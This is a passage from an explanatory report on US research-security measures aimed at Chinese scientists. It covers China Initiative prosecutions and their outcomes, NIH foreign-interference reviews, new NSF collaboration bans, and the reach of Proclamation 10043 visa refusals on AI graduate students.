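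He then arranged a semester without teaching, supposedly to concentrate on research, and left the disclosure section of his annual Kansas form blank in September 2018. From that December until his arrest in August 2019, he spent most of his time in China, setting up a laboratory and recruiting students. But prosecutors had no signed contract and no evidence that Fuzhou had paid him. Kansas was also delighted with his research, and in April 2019 it gave him an award for outstanding scholarship, which his wife collected because he was in China.

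Prosecutors brought ten charges, and over five years they lost all of them:

| Stage | What happened to the ten charges |
|---|---|
| Before trial | Prosecutors dropped two |
| Jury verdict, April 2022 | Four acquittals; convictions on three counts of wire fraud and one of false statement |
| Trial judge, September 2022 | Acquittal on the three fraud counts |
| Appeals court, July 2024 | Reversal of the false-statement conviction |

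The trial judge agreed that Tao had been deceptive but found that the deception had not brought him any money or property. He was already entitled to his Kansas salary because he was doing the work for it, and he successfully carried out the research his grants paid for. According to ArentFox Schiff (2022), the law firm that defended him, the judge also did not accept that keeping one's salary can be the object of wire fraud. In January 2023 she sentenced him on the remaining count to time served and two years of supervised release.

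The appeals court assumed, without deciding, that the blank form was a lie, and asked what federal decision it could have influenced. Kansas had applied for Tao's last two grants in October and December 2017. The NSF awarded its grant in June 2018, and the Energy Department awarded its grant on 18 September. Tao filed the form on 25 September, and Kansas never applied for another grant for him. Two of the three judges found that, with no application pending, there was no funding decision left for the form to influence.

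Prosecutors also argued that the NSF relied on universities to manage conflicts of interest. But the NSF's policy covered financial interests above $10,000 that the funded research might affect. It did not cover demands on a professor's time, and prosecutors had not shown that Tao had such a financial interest. Finally, they argued that both agencies had suspended his grants after learning the truth. Moritz wrote that this "borders on misrepresentation", because the agencies had acted after the indictment, and prosecutors cannot make a statement important to an agency by charging someone over it.

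The third judge, Mary Briscoe, would have upheld the conviction. She thought it was enough that agencies paying for a professor's research would want to know about a competing job, even if no application was pending. Her view fits the purpose of disclosure better, since a professor can become overcommitted halfway through a grant. But the majority had a good reason to require an actual decision. Without that requirement, almost any false answer on a university's internal form could become a federal crime if the university had federal grants.

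The result still depended heavily on timing, because the same blank form might well have supported a conviction if Kansas had been seeking a new grant for Tao that autumn. Kansas dismissed him after the verdict and later refused to reinstate him, and he sued the university in January 2025.

### Would the fraud charges fail today?

One of Varlan's reasons for acquitting Hu is no longer good law. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Kousisis v. United States*, about a contractor who won painting work on public projects in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The painting was satisfactory and the government lost no money on it. The court still unanimously upheld the convictions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains. A person who uses a material lie to obtain money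 can be guilty of wire fraud even if the victim gets full value in return.

That is very close to what prosecutors had said about NASA. Hu would probably still have won, because they had not proved he knew the China rule covered his Beijing job. Tao's fraud acquittal also looks fairly safe, at least for the grants, because Kansas had submitted both applications before China selected him. A professor who now lies about a Chinese job in the grant application itself would be at greater legal risk than either man.

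How much more is unclear, because the Supreme Court did not settle how important the lie must be. One possible test is whether a reasonable person would care about the lie. A stricter test would require the lie to go to the essence of the bargain, and a professor could argue that the essence of a research grant is the research.

### Charles Lieber

Lieber was the most eminent academic defendant and one of the few not of Chinese descent. He chaired Harvard's chemistry department and was known for his work on nanoscale wires. When prosecutors charged him in January 2020, they said he had joined Thousand Talents through Wuhan University of Technology, under a contract worth up to $50,000 a month, plus living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory.

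Prosecutors charged Charles Lieber with six counts, none of them for defrauding his funders. Two were for false statements about his ties to China. In 2018 he told Defense Department investigators that he had never been asked to join China's Thousand Talents program. Harvard then told the National Institutes of Health, relying on what he had said, that he had no formal link with Wuhan University of Technology after 2012. The other four counts were for failing to declare his Chinese income and bank account.

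In December 2021 a jury took less than three hours to convict the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber on all six counts. In April 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail and two years of supervised release, the first six months confined to his home. He also had to pay a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in unpaid tax. Prosecutors had asked for 90 days in prison.

The case against Lieber avoided the problems that caused the other three to fail. Officials had asked him directly about his Chinese post, so the case did not depend on whether an ambiguous form covered it. Their inquiries were still open when he answered, so his answers could affect what the agencies did next. The tax charges did not depend on the agencies at all. Because prosecutors had not alleged grant fraud, it did not matter whether Harvard's funders had received the research they paid for.

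Lieber's conviction therefore only weakly supports the idea that hiding a foreign job is itself a fraud on the funder. Thomas concludes from the trial that Lieber did not set out to exploit American institutions, but got into legal trouble by being careless about his work in China and his dealings with investigators. "Careless" is a rather mild word for someone who failed to declare income, but the jury could convict him without finding that he planned to pass research to China.

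Lieber, a leading American nanoscientist whose case was the programme's most successful prosecution of a professor, left Harvard and in 2025 took a full-time post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen. He might have gone anyway, but after the conviction he had little prospect of running a large federally funded laboratory in the United States.

Two other academics were also convicted on only some of the charges against them. Simon Ang, an engineer at the University of Arkansas, pleaded guilty to lying to federal investigators about Chinese patents that named him as an inventor, and agreed to a year in prison. Prosecutors dropped the charges concerning his undisclosed Chinese funding and businesses. Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician at Southern Illinois University, received a year's probation for not reporting a Chinese bank account. The jury cleared him of lying to the NSF, and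 the judge had already thrown out two fraud charges.

Zhengdong Cheng, a materials scientist at Texas A&M University, came closest to a conviction on the original theory. Thomas (2022), in *'China Initiative' Prosecutions Winding Down*, reports that Cheng admitted making false statements to NASA in a grant application, repaid the $86,876 grant and paid a $20,000 fine. In return, prosecutors dropped the fraud and conspiracy charges. The agreed sentence was the 13 months he had already spent in jail, so he had a strong reason to plead guilty even if he could have won at trial.

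### How many worked on AI?

Very few of the academics charged worked on AI. An exact count is not possible because the Justice Department never published a breakdown by field, but most of the prominent cases were in other subjects. Hu worked on lasers and nanomaterials, Chen on heat transfer, Tao on catalysis and Lieber on nanoscale chemistry. Ang was an electrical engineer, and Qing Wang of the Cleveland Clinic, whose case prosecutors dropped in July 2021, was a geneticist.

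The charged professor whose work was closest to AI was probably Lin Yang of the University of Florida, who used machine learning to analyse medical images. Prosecutors accused him of hiding a Chinese company and a post in a talent programme while he held a $1.75 million federal grant for software that analyses images of muscle. He had left for China in 2019, before the indictment, and has not stood trial. Turab Lookman, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, used machine learning to search for new materials. He admitted lying about Thousand Talents and received five years' probation and a $75,000 fine. Neither case was about AI as a sensitive technology.

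The China Initiative therefore removed few, if any, AI professors from American universities. If it reduced joint AI research, it must have done so mainly through its effect on people who were never charged.

### The visa cases of 2020

AI was more prominent in a separate group of cases against visiting researchers and students. In more than 25 American cities in the summer of 2020, the FBI interviewed Chinese visa holders it suspected of hiding links to the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. Prosecutors charged several with visa fraud, mainly for answering "no" to the visa application question about whether they had ever served in the military.

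Two of the five academics whose cases prosecutors later dropped worked on machine learning. Kaikai Zhao was a graduate student in machine learning and AI at Indiana University. Prosecutors said he had served at China's National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces, and had attended an air force academy. They also had a photograph of him in uniform. Lei Guan, a visiting researcher in mathematics at UCLA, came from the same university and worked on ways to train neural networks. Agents investigating whether he had sent sensitive software to China saw him throw away a damaged hard drive, and prosecutors also charged him with destroying evidence.

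The other three, Juan Tang at the University of California, Davis, Chen Song at Stanford and Xin Wang at the University of California, San Francisco, were in medical research. Much of the dispute was over what counts as military service. China's armed forces run hospitals and universities with many civilian employees, who may wear uniforms without being soldiers in the ordinary sense. A "no" on the visa form could be a lie or an honest answer, depending on the person's status and how they understood the question.

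The Justice Department dropped the five cases in July 2021, before a jury had decided any of them. It said the defendants had already spent longer in detention or under restrictions than they were likely to get as a sentence. By then, FBI analysts' doubts that military links were a sign of concealment had also become a problem for the prosecution. Prosecutors had charged Zhao and Guan over their visas and, in Guan's case, the hard drive, but never charged either man with stealing AI research.

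The case of Yanqing Ye fits the security concern better. Prosecutors said that Ye, a former Boston University student, was a lieutenant in the Chinese army who had carried out assignments for her superiors while at the university. These allegedly included looking up American military websites and gathering information on two US scientists who worked on robotics and computer science. Ye had returned to China before prosecutors announced the charges in January 2020, so no court has tested that account either.

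## What pressure came outside the courts, and what continued after 2022?

Far more academics lost their jobs after a letter from a funding agency than after a criminal charge. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) began asking universities about individual scientists in July 2018, a few months before Sessions announced the China Initiative. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NIH had taken up 273 cases by June 2026, and that 122 of the scientists had resigned or lost their posts. Courts had convicted only three of the 273, including Lieber.

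### The NIH letters

NIH had long encouraged work with China. In 2010 it set up a formal partnership with the country's National Natural Science Foundation, according to ProPublica's *The Trump Administration Drove Him Back to China*. NIH began looking into foreign interference in 2016. Michael Lauer, the official in charge of its outside grants, explained the agency's reasons in a 2021 summary of its findings, *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes*. He wrote that some scientists had hidden foreign jobs and grants, so that NIH paid for work another funder was already supporting. Others had hidden stakes in foreign companies, and one had sent colleagues' confidential grant applications to scientists in China.

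About half of the 273 cases began with NIH staff, who noticed that a scientist's publications didn't match the grant paperwork. A paper might acknowledge a Chinese funder that the scientist had never mentioned to NIH. Institutions reported another 31%, and the FBI referred 19%.

NIH then wrote to the university, which questioned the scientist and searched for contracts and foreign grant applications. NIH called this a "compliance review" and distinguished it from a government investigation. NIH (2024) told Congress that if the answers were unsatisfactory, it could seek repayment, suspend or end a grant, or pass information to law enforcement.

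The distinction probably meant little to the scientist. The university held the grant, so it had a strong reason to satisfy NIH and less reason to defend one professor. Steven Pei, a physicist at the University of Houston, told ProPublica that universities "throw the researchers under the bus" when they are under pressure.

Unlike a prosecutor, a university could act on an omission without proving in public that the professor had knowingly lied. Mervis (2023) reported in *Pall of Suspicion* that universities treated the cases as confidential personnel matters and that Lauer defended the secrecy as a protection for the scientists. But it also kept outsiders from checking whether the punishments were fair. Of the five scientists whose cases Mervis described, only one had fought back successfully, winning a large settlement from the university that dismissed her.

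NIH's figures suggest that most of the undisclosed ties were real:

| Finding in the 273 cases, to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Undisclosed foreign affiliation | 87% |
| Undisclosed grant support | 72% |
| Undisclosed talent programme award | 51% |
| No violation | 4% |
| Scientist resigned or lost the job | 45% |
| Scientist removed from NIH grants, including those who left | 66% |

Some of the conduct was serious. Lauer described a scientist, a composite of several real cases, who ran a second laboratory abroad on a six-month contract. He had an NIH proposal translated, submitted it to a foreign funder and got paid twice for the same project. His medical school repaid NIH more than $1 million.

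The table doesn't show how many cases were like that. NIH counted any undisclosed grant or talent award as a serious violation, and its figures don't separate deliberate lies from misunderstandings. Some were probably misunderstandings, since the American Institute of Physics reported in 2022 that agencies were trying to clarify their rules to reduce unintentional omissions. The high rate of violations also reflects selection, because NIH contacted institutions about only 38% of the 721 scientists it had received allegations about.

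China was the country of concern in 89% of the cases, and about three-quarters of the scientists described themselves as Asian. Valdez and colleagues attribute this to Chinese recruitment efforts. NIH later acknowledged that its investigations had created a "difficult climate" for Asian scientists but did not apologise, according to NextShark's *NIH acknowledges ‘difficult climate’ for Asian scientists created by China Initiative*.

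New NIH cases peaked in 2019, but the agency's reviews continued after the China Initiative ended. JD Supra's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers ‘Trusted Asians’ Support But Cases, Questions Linger* reported that 61 were still open in mid-2024. Two years later, 26 remained open. The NSF acted on a smaller scale, suspending 24 grants and terminating 16 others over foreign affiliations between 2019 and October 2023, according to figures cited by The Daily Northwestern, a student newspaper.

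### Jane Wu

Jane Wu, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, was working on six NIH grants when the agency began to examine her ties to China in 2019. She had come to the United States for a doctorate in 1986 and had been a citizen since 2000. By 2010 she was collaborating with a biophysics institute in Beijing. John Kessler, a former chair of her department, says the dean's office had called that partnership "fine" (Tong, 2025, *NIH probe and lab closure preceded Northwestern University professor’s death, lawsuit says*).

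During the review, Northwestern barred Wu from NIH-funded research and gave grants she held to Kessler and another colleague. NIH ended its review in 2023 without finding wrongdoing, and prosecutors never charged her. By then she had lost staff and years of research.

Her family's lawsuit alleges that Northwestern cut her pay in January 2024 because she was not doing research, and closed part of her laboratory the next month. In May the medical school decided to close the rest while she was preparing a new grant application, for which Lauer had confirmed she was eligible. Later that month police removed her from her office, and she spent two weeks in a psychiatric unit, leaving the day after the grant deadline. She died by suicide on 10 July 2024, aged 60.

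The family accuses Northwestern of discrimination and says that forced hospitalisation contributed to Wu's death. The university "vehemently denies" the allegations, according to *Family sues after researcher's death, alleging university's probe led to suicide* (Feng, 2026). Wu's department chair denies announcing the laboratory's closure or having any part in her hospitalisation. In July 2026 a judge allowed eight of the nine counts to proceed, according to *Judge Largely Denies Northwestern’s Motion to Dismiss* (2026) by Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group that supports the family. The ruling does not establish what Northwestern did, because at this stage a judge decides only whether the claims would be legally valid if true.

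A suicide rarely has a single cause, and Northwestern made the decisions closest to Wu's death after NIH had cleared her. But she had already lost the grants and staff she needed to keep her laboratory because of the review, and being cleared did not restore them. One grant was still with a colleague in 2024.

### From disclosure to prohibition

The government first tried to make the disclosure rules clearer and stricter. The CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress passed in the summer of 2022, required funding agencies to bar members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from their grants and to make applicants certify that they did not belong to one. Agencies also began moving to common disclosure forms. Clearer questions should protect scientists in Chen's position, but they also make false answers much easier to punish.

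The House Select Committee on China, chaired by Republican John Moolenaar, wanted to go further. It investigated Pentagon-funded research with Chinese partners, joint institutes with ties to the Chinese military, and federal money for Chinese graduate students. Disclosure could do little about the committee's main concern, collaboration with military-linked universities, because joint papers are already public. Moolenaar used the committee's reports to argue for the SAFE Research Act, according to AIP.

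That bill would have barred federal science agencies from funding researchers who had collaborated with institutions it treated as hostile in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It covered the previous five years, so scientists could have become ineligible because of work that was acceptable at the time. It counted conferences and study-abroad programmes as collaboration, according to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025). Agency heads could have granted waivers.

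The House included the bill in its version of the annual defence act. The presidents of the two main associations of research universities asked Congress to remove it, in a letter published by AAU, one of the associations. Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) reports that more than 750 scholars signed another letter. Negotiators dropped the bill in December 2025. AIP reported that they kept a milder provision that discourages the Pentagon from funding basic research with certain Chinese and Russian institutions.

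Attempts to revive the China Initiative itself also failed. In September 2024 the House voted to bring it back as the "CCP Initiative", but the Senate never passed the measure. A report accompanying a 2026 spending bill called for re-establishing the programme. Lawmakers removed that language after 82 civil rights organisations objected, according to *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026).

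In 2026, members of both chambers of the U.S. Congress proposed the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, which would bar using federal grants for research with any institution on a government restricted list. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

The agencies did not wait for Congress to act. In July 2026 the NSF announced that it would prohibit collaborations with flagged Chinese institutions instead of judging them case by case (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). According to SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, the restricted lists include hundreds of leading Chinese universities and laboratories, and the policy would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions. The Pentagon had already taken similar steps.

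The planned NSF rule would restrict what researchers do as well as how grant money is used. The University of Kentucky told its staff that the lead researchers on an NSF award could not, while the award lasts, collaborate with a listed institution or its employees, hold a post there or accept its research support. They would have to certify compliance when they apply. The University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities* warns that this affects work with the university's own former researchers. A supervisor leading an NSF award could no longer work with a former student who had gone home to a job at a listed university. The NSF intended the rule to start on 1 October 2026, but in September Kentucky still described it as forthcoming.

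NIH and NASA have been less open about their restrictions. In spring 2026 some NIH grantees said officials had told them to remove papers with foreign co-authors from their progress reports. NASA told other researchers that their papers with researchers in China might have broken its rules. Neither agency had published new guidance, according to SEJ's *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators*. Observers warned that scientists would leave foreign co-authors off future papers. If that happens, the number of joint papers could fall faster than collaboration does.

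R&D World reports that NASA also warned of possible lawsuits under the False Claims Act. This law lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. The government only has to show that its case is more likely true than not, which is much easier than proving a crime. In Hu's case, which involved the same NASA restriction on China, prosecutors failed to prove criminal intent.

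### "China Initiative 2.0"

Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Chen, said at an event in June 2026 that the United States was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China (Seth, 2026, *China Initiative 2.0*). Some of his clients had their homes searched, and others were stopped by border officers. Most investigations had not led to charges. Clay Zhu, a lawyer who also spoke at the event, said the authorities had moved from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which attracts less attention.

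As defence lawyers, both men meet people under suspicion, so they are well placed to notice a change. They cannot measure it, because the government publishes no count of the researchers it has questioned or searched.

Starting in June 2025, federal prosecutors charged five Chinese researchers connected with the University of Michigan and one at Indiana University. All were visiting or early-career scientists, whereas the best-known defendants of the China Initiative were established professors. The new cases mostly concerned undeclared biological samples and false statements to officials.

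Yunqing Jian, the first of the Michigan researchers, pleaded guilty to smuggling a fungus that causes crop blight and lying to the FBI about it. The United States deported her after five months in custody. Chengxuan Han had mailed concealed roundworm material to a Michigan laboratory before arriving for a temporary stay there. She pleaded no contest to smuggling and making false statements, and spent three months in jail before she was deported.

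At Indiana, Youhuang Xiang had received DNA from *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, in a package labelled as women's underwear. Border officers questioned him at Chicago's O'Hare airport in November 2025 as he returned from a research trip to Britain. The Justice Department says he first denied knowing about any smuggling and then admitted the label was false. Officers cancelled his visa on the spot, and the FBI arrested him. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, and the United States deported him too.

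In a Justice Department statement, Pam Bondi, then attorney general, said that smuggling biological material "under the guise of 'research'" threatened national and agricultural security. There is a sound case for import controls on plant diseases, and a scientist who mislabels a package prevents inspectors from judging the risk. Critics objected to treating such offences as a security threat. Roger Innes, an Indiana plant biologist who examined the evidence for Jian's lawyers, said her fungus posed no danger to anyone in the United States.

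The other three Michigan researchers, Xu Bai, Fengfan Zhang and Zhiyong Zhang, spent more than three months in jail over Han's packages. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the charges at the Justice Department's request, and they went home. Defence lawyers said China's consulate in Chicago had intervened (White, 2026, *China’s government intervenes to show Michigan scientists were carrying worms*). One lawyer had been negotiating a plea to a minor offence when prosecutors dropped the case.

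FDD's *U.S. Prosecution of Chinese Scientists May Have Been Abandoned* (2026), from a think tank that favours tougher research security, criticises the decision as a dangerous precedent and says there was strong evidence of links to the Chinese military. But most of what it cites concerns Han's former university and a dean she had worked with there, so it reveals little about the three men. Its worry about precedent is more persuasive, since prosecutors either gave up a sound case for diplomatic reasons or had kept three people in jail over a weak one.

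In June 2025 Moolenaar, Walberg and Babin (2025), the chairs of three House committees, wrote to the University of Michigan's president about a pattern of Chinese researchers with Communist Party ties, including Han, who had been secretary of a student Party branch. The Education Department opened an investigation of the university the next month, according to Michigan Public's *University of Michigan faces federal investigation after arrest of 2 Chinese scientists* (2025).

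In May 2026 Indiana University locked Innes, by then a prominent critic of the prosecutions, out of his laboratory. Science's *After USDA request, Indiana plant biologist locked out of lab by school* (2026) reports that the university acted at the request of the Department of Agriculture, one of his federal funders. Critics called the lockout retaliation. The laboratory had reopened by late May.

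Questioning alone can frighten people badly. On 18 March 2026, two Homeland Security officers interviewed Danhao Wang, a semiconductor researcher at Michigan, for about half an hour. He consulted a lawyer, who tried to reassure him, and died by suicide the following night. The World Socialist Web Site's *Campus police report sheds new light on suicide* (2026) blames his death on a political campaign against Chinese researchers. The police report it cites confirms the interview but omits what the officers asked, so it does not show how far the questioning contributed to his death.

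### Were AI researchers affected?

Few of the people in these cases worked on AI. NIH pays for medical research, and the Michigan and Indiana prosecutions were about biology. Prosecutors charged Han over roundworms, although FDD notes that her former university has military-linked AI laboratories and that her studies had ties to AI.

The closest case is probably Xiaofeng Wang's. In March 2025 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security searched two homes associated with Wang, a cybersecurity professor at Indiana University, and the university abruptly dismissed him and his wife. Whatever the agents were looking for, a search like this could worry Chinese-born computer scientists elsewhere.

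The NSF's planned ban would affect AI researchers much more directly, because the agency is the main federal funder of academic computer science. A professor with an NSF grant could not write an AI paper with a colleague at a Beijing university on a restricted list, even if both disclosed everything. The NSF announced the ban only in July 2026, so it cannot explain any earlier fall in joint AI papers.

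## Which Chinese graduate students did visa rules keep out?

The visa rules affected AI research more directly than the prosecutions or the NIH letters, because they targeted technical fields. From 2018 the State Department could give some Chinese graduate students shorter visas, and from 2020 it could refuse visas to those with certain links to military-civil fusion. The refusals seem to have mainly affected science and engineering graduates of a small group of Chinese universities, most of which have close ties to the defence industry.

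### One-year visas

From November 2014, Chinese students could get visas valid for up to five years. On 11 June 2018 the State Department allowed its consular officers in China to cut this limit to one year for some graduate students. Boston University's *Changes to visa length for some Chinese students* (2018) listed these students' fields as robotics, aviation and high-tech manufacturing. The department did not publish its instructions.

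A US student visa is permission to travel to the border, and it only has to be valid on the day the student enters. A doctoral student with a one-year visa could therefore stay after it expired and finish the degree. But if the student then went home for a holiday, they needed a new visa to come back, which the consulate could refuse.

*New US Visa Screening Measures Target Chinese Citizens Studying ‘Sensitive’ Subjects* (Ambrose, 2018) describes a Senate hearing held a few days before the change. Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator, asked how officials would avoid punishing harmless students "simply because they happen to be Chinese". Edward Ramotowski, a senior visa official, replied that the instructions applied only to certain people in sensitive fields and did not bar anyone from the country.

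The department wanted more power than this. In evidence for the same hearing, it argued that it lacked the authority to refuse Chinese students and researchers it considered a risk (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, CSET, 2021). Trump gave it that authority two years later.

### How Proclamation 10043 works

Starting 1 June 2020, *Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020) suspended the entry of certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. It covers only F visas, for students, and J visas, for exchange visitors, including many visiting researchers. It does not apply to scientists whom universities hire on H-1B skilled-worker visas, or to undergraduates, permanent residents or spouses of US citizens.

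The order bars everyone else who has a link to a Chinese organisation that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. Current funding from the organisation counts as a link, as does any past or present job, study or research there. There is no time limit, so a bachelor's degree earned there ten years ago is enough.

The order defines military-civil fusion as Chinese efforts to acquire foreign technology and divert it to the armed forces. It does not explain what an organisation must do to count as supporting those efforts. Other US government documents define the term differently.

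A person with such a link can still get a visa to work in a field that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security decide "would not contribute" to military-civil fusion. Zwetsloot and colleagues looked at Chinese lists of priority technologies and guessed that no science or engineering subject would be exempt. AI almost certainly isn't, since it was already on a 2002 version of the list of sensitive technologies that consular officers use to screen applicants.

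The Secretary of State, or an official acting for the secretary, decides in his or her "sole discretion" who meets the test. The order also directed the secretary to consider revoking the visas of people already in the United States. The order lasts until a president cancels it.

The US government never published a list of the institutions covered by the visa rules, because China could have found ways around it. Zwetsloot and colleagues accept that vagueness helps officials respond to China's changing tactics, but warn that it can also "stymie oversight". Without a list, applicants could also spend months getting into an American university without knowing whether they were eligible to enter the country.

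Outsiders therefore had to work out the list. Zwetsloot and colleagues settled on 11 civilian universities. Seven are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which China's industry ministry supervises and which have long had strong ties to the armed forces. The other four were on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations that Washington considers a threat. Military universities, such as the one Kaikai Zhao and Lei Guan came from, were an obvious addition.

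Reports of refusals fit this guess. *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, names Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications among the universities whose graduates the United States turned away. All three are on the CSET list.

### An AI applicant from Harbin

Suppose a student earns a computer science degree at Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, and an American university admits her to a doctorate in machine learning. The order applies to her because she needs an F visa for graduate study. Her degree links her to a university that officials probably count as supporting military-civil fusion, and her field is not exempt.

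A consular officer can refuse a Chinese graduate student a visa without any evidence that she has worked on a weapon, served in the army or received army funding. *Students hit out at US visa refusals*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quotes a refusal sheet with the handwritten reason "because of attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology".

Tsinghua University also has laboratories with military ties, but it is not among the 11, so a Tsinghua graduate with the same plans would probably have got a visa. The rules would also not have kept out the student from Harbin if she had gone to the United States for her first degree instead.

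The rules could also keep out students who were well into an American degree. The PIE News, which covers international education, describes a fifth-year doctoral student who worked on AI in transportation and had lived in the United States since 2018. After she visited her family in China, the US government cited the proclamation and refused her a visa to return. She had to continue her course remotely and could not complete the doctorate. She could probably have finished it if she had stayed in the United States.

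### How many people did it stop?

Zwetsloot and colleagues estimated that the proclamation would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. They used the employment reports that Chinese universities publish about their graduates to count the people who went straight from the 11 universities to further study in the United States in 2019, and found 2,847. They then added an allowance for people the reports missed, such as graduates who had worked for a few years first or who would be blocked because of their employer. Unnamed officials had given reporters the same range.

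The study describes this as a low-confidence estimate, and even the starting figure is uncertain. Four of the 11 universities didn't report how many graduates went to the United States, so the study assumed that 32% of their graduates who went abroad went there, the average for the other seven. Those four universities account for nearly half of the 2,847.

Zwetsloot and colleagues estimated that the order would block between 16% and 27% of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year. US officials often cited a figure of about 1%, which compared the few thousand people affected with all 370,000 Chinese students in the country. Most of those students were undergraduates, recent graduates in work or people in exempt subjects, and they had arrived over several years.

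About three-quarters of those affected were probably master's students. The study estimated that these universities accounted for around 820 new doctoral students a year, or about one in eight of the Chinese students starting science and engineering doctorates. The doctoral figure is more relevant to AI laboratories, where doctoral students do much of the research.

Actual refusals were lower. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by September 2020. Its *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities*, an annual count of refusals by legal ground, at first listed refusals under the proclamation separately. By 2022 it gave only a total for all presidential proclamations that suspend entry, including those aimed at other countries. The 2021 figure comes from Law and Border, a law firm's site that cites the department's statistics.

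| Fiscal year (to 30 September) | Refusals | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 107 | Proclamation 10043 |
| 2021 | 1,964 | Proclamation 10043 |
| 2022 | 1,764 | All such proclamations (State Department) |
| 2023 | 1,209 | All such proclamations (State Department) |
| 2024 | 1,102 | All such proclamations (State Department) |

The first figure is tiny because the order was only four months old and the pandemic had closed most visa services. The last three are upper limits, and the true numbers could be much lower. The United States issued about 65,000 student visas to Chinese citizens in fiscal 2022, according to China Daily's *Students from China welcome at US colleges*. Even if every refusal in the 2022 total was under Proclamation 10043, there were fewer than three refusals for every 100 visas issued.

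These counts do not disprove the CSET estimate, which includes people who never applied because they expected a refusal. CSET thought this group might be the majority, but nobody has counted it, so the higher figure remains a guess. The records support at most about 2,000 refusals a year, plus an unknown number of students who chose another country or stayed at home.

### Judging people by their university

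The practical case for the rule is that a consular officer can easily check where an applicant studied, but has no good way to find out what the applicant intends to do in ten years. In the proclamation, Trump took up the older worry about "non-traditional collectors" and argued that students and researchers with links to the armed forces were at high risk of pressure or recruitment. Many graduates of the Seven Sons do go on to work for the military or state-owned defence companies.

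An engineer can learn to build better image-recognition systems in an American laboratory, then take a job with one of those companies and help it without stealing anything. A visa rule can prevent this, but a prosecutor could not, because there is no theft to prosecute. In a Foreign Affairs article that Zwetsloot and colleagues quote, Anja Manuel and Kathleen Hicks thought the order made "perfect sense" if officials defined it narrowly, but feared that a broad reading would shut out thousands of people with no ties to the military.

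Critics objected that the rule doesn't assess applicants individually. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, complained that its criteria were too broad and that it blocked students because of the universities they had attended, The PIE News reported. Many applicants chose their university at about 18. The Seven Sons are among China's elite universities, and it is unclear how many students consider defence work when they apply. Some of those refused formed a group called Academics No Borders to lobby for their return, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese students accused of ‘military ties’ lobby to re-enter US* (2021).

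If officials apply the test only to the 11 universities, it also misses graduates of military-linked laboratories elsewhere. Adding the ten Chinese universities that send the most doctoral students to America would close that gap, but would probably block more than half of all incoming Chinese doctoral students. The H-1B exemption is also odd, because China experts and university officials generally consider established researchers a bigger risk than students.

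American Action Forum's *The Immigration Suspension Impacting Chinese International Students* argues that the order may be redundant because export controls and the Visa Mantis security check for visa applicants already protect university research. This is not very convincing, because the State Department had said it lacked the power to refuse some applicants it was worried about.

A better objection is that refusing a student can help China, since most Chinese graduates of American AI doctorates used to stay in the United States. Graduates of the 11 universities may have been less likely to stay, but if even half would have stayed, the rule keeps out many people who would have spent their careers in American laboratories and companies. Zwetsloot and colleagues took no position on whether the policy worked, and said judging the risk from these students would take more research.

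### From Biden to Trump's second term

Joe Biden could have cancelled the proclamation at any time but kept it for his whole term. Caixin's *The Impact of U.S. Ban on Chinese Researchers on International Study Plans* reported in July 2021, citing Chinese state media, that more than 500 science and engineering graduate students had been unable to get visas because of it. AAU, the American Council on Education and 39 other associations asked the State Department for a briefing, saying they had heard troubling reports that officials were applying the order very broadly.

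Most universities probably saw few cases. Boston University told students in *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* (2021, updated August 2024) that the order was still in effect. It said many of its Chinese students were still getting visas, but a few graduate students had been refused. Border officers had also taken some students aside for questioning on arrival.

Trump's second administration threatened the visas of many more students. On 28 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or studying in "critical fields". He also promised closer scrutiny of new applicants from mainland China and Hong Kong. Rubio did not define critical fields, though any definition would very likely include AI. The Niskanen Center's *How will revoking Chinese student visas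 actually work* estimated that over 150,000 students were at risk, more than half of all those from mainland China and Hong Kong.

At about the same time, the State Department stopped scheduling new interviews for student visa applicants from all countries. It resumed in June 2025 but required applicants to make their social media accounts public so that officials could check them.

Visa revocations do not seem to have reached the scale the Niskanen Center feared. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the State Department revoked over 100,000 visas in the administration's first year, but that figure covers all nationalities and is not limited to students. The number of Chinese students fell by only 4% in 2025/26. Enrolment is an imperfect check because losing a visa does not automatically force a student to leave, but revoking more than half of all Chinese students' visas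 would surely have caused a larger drop.

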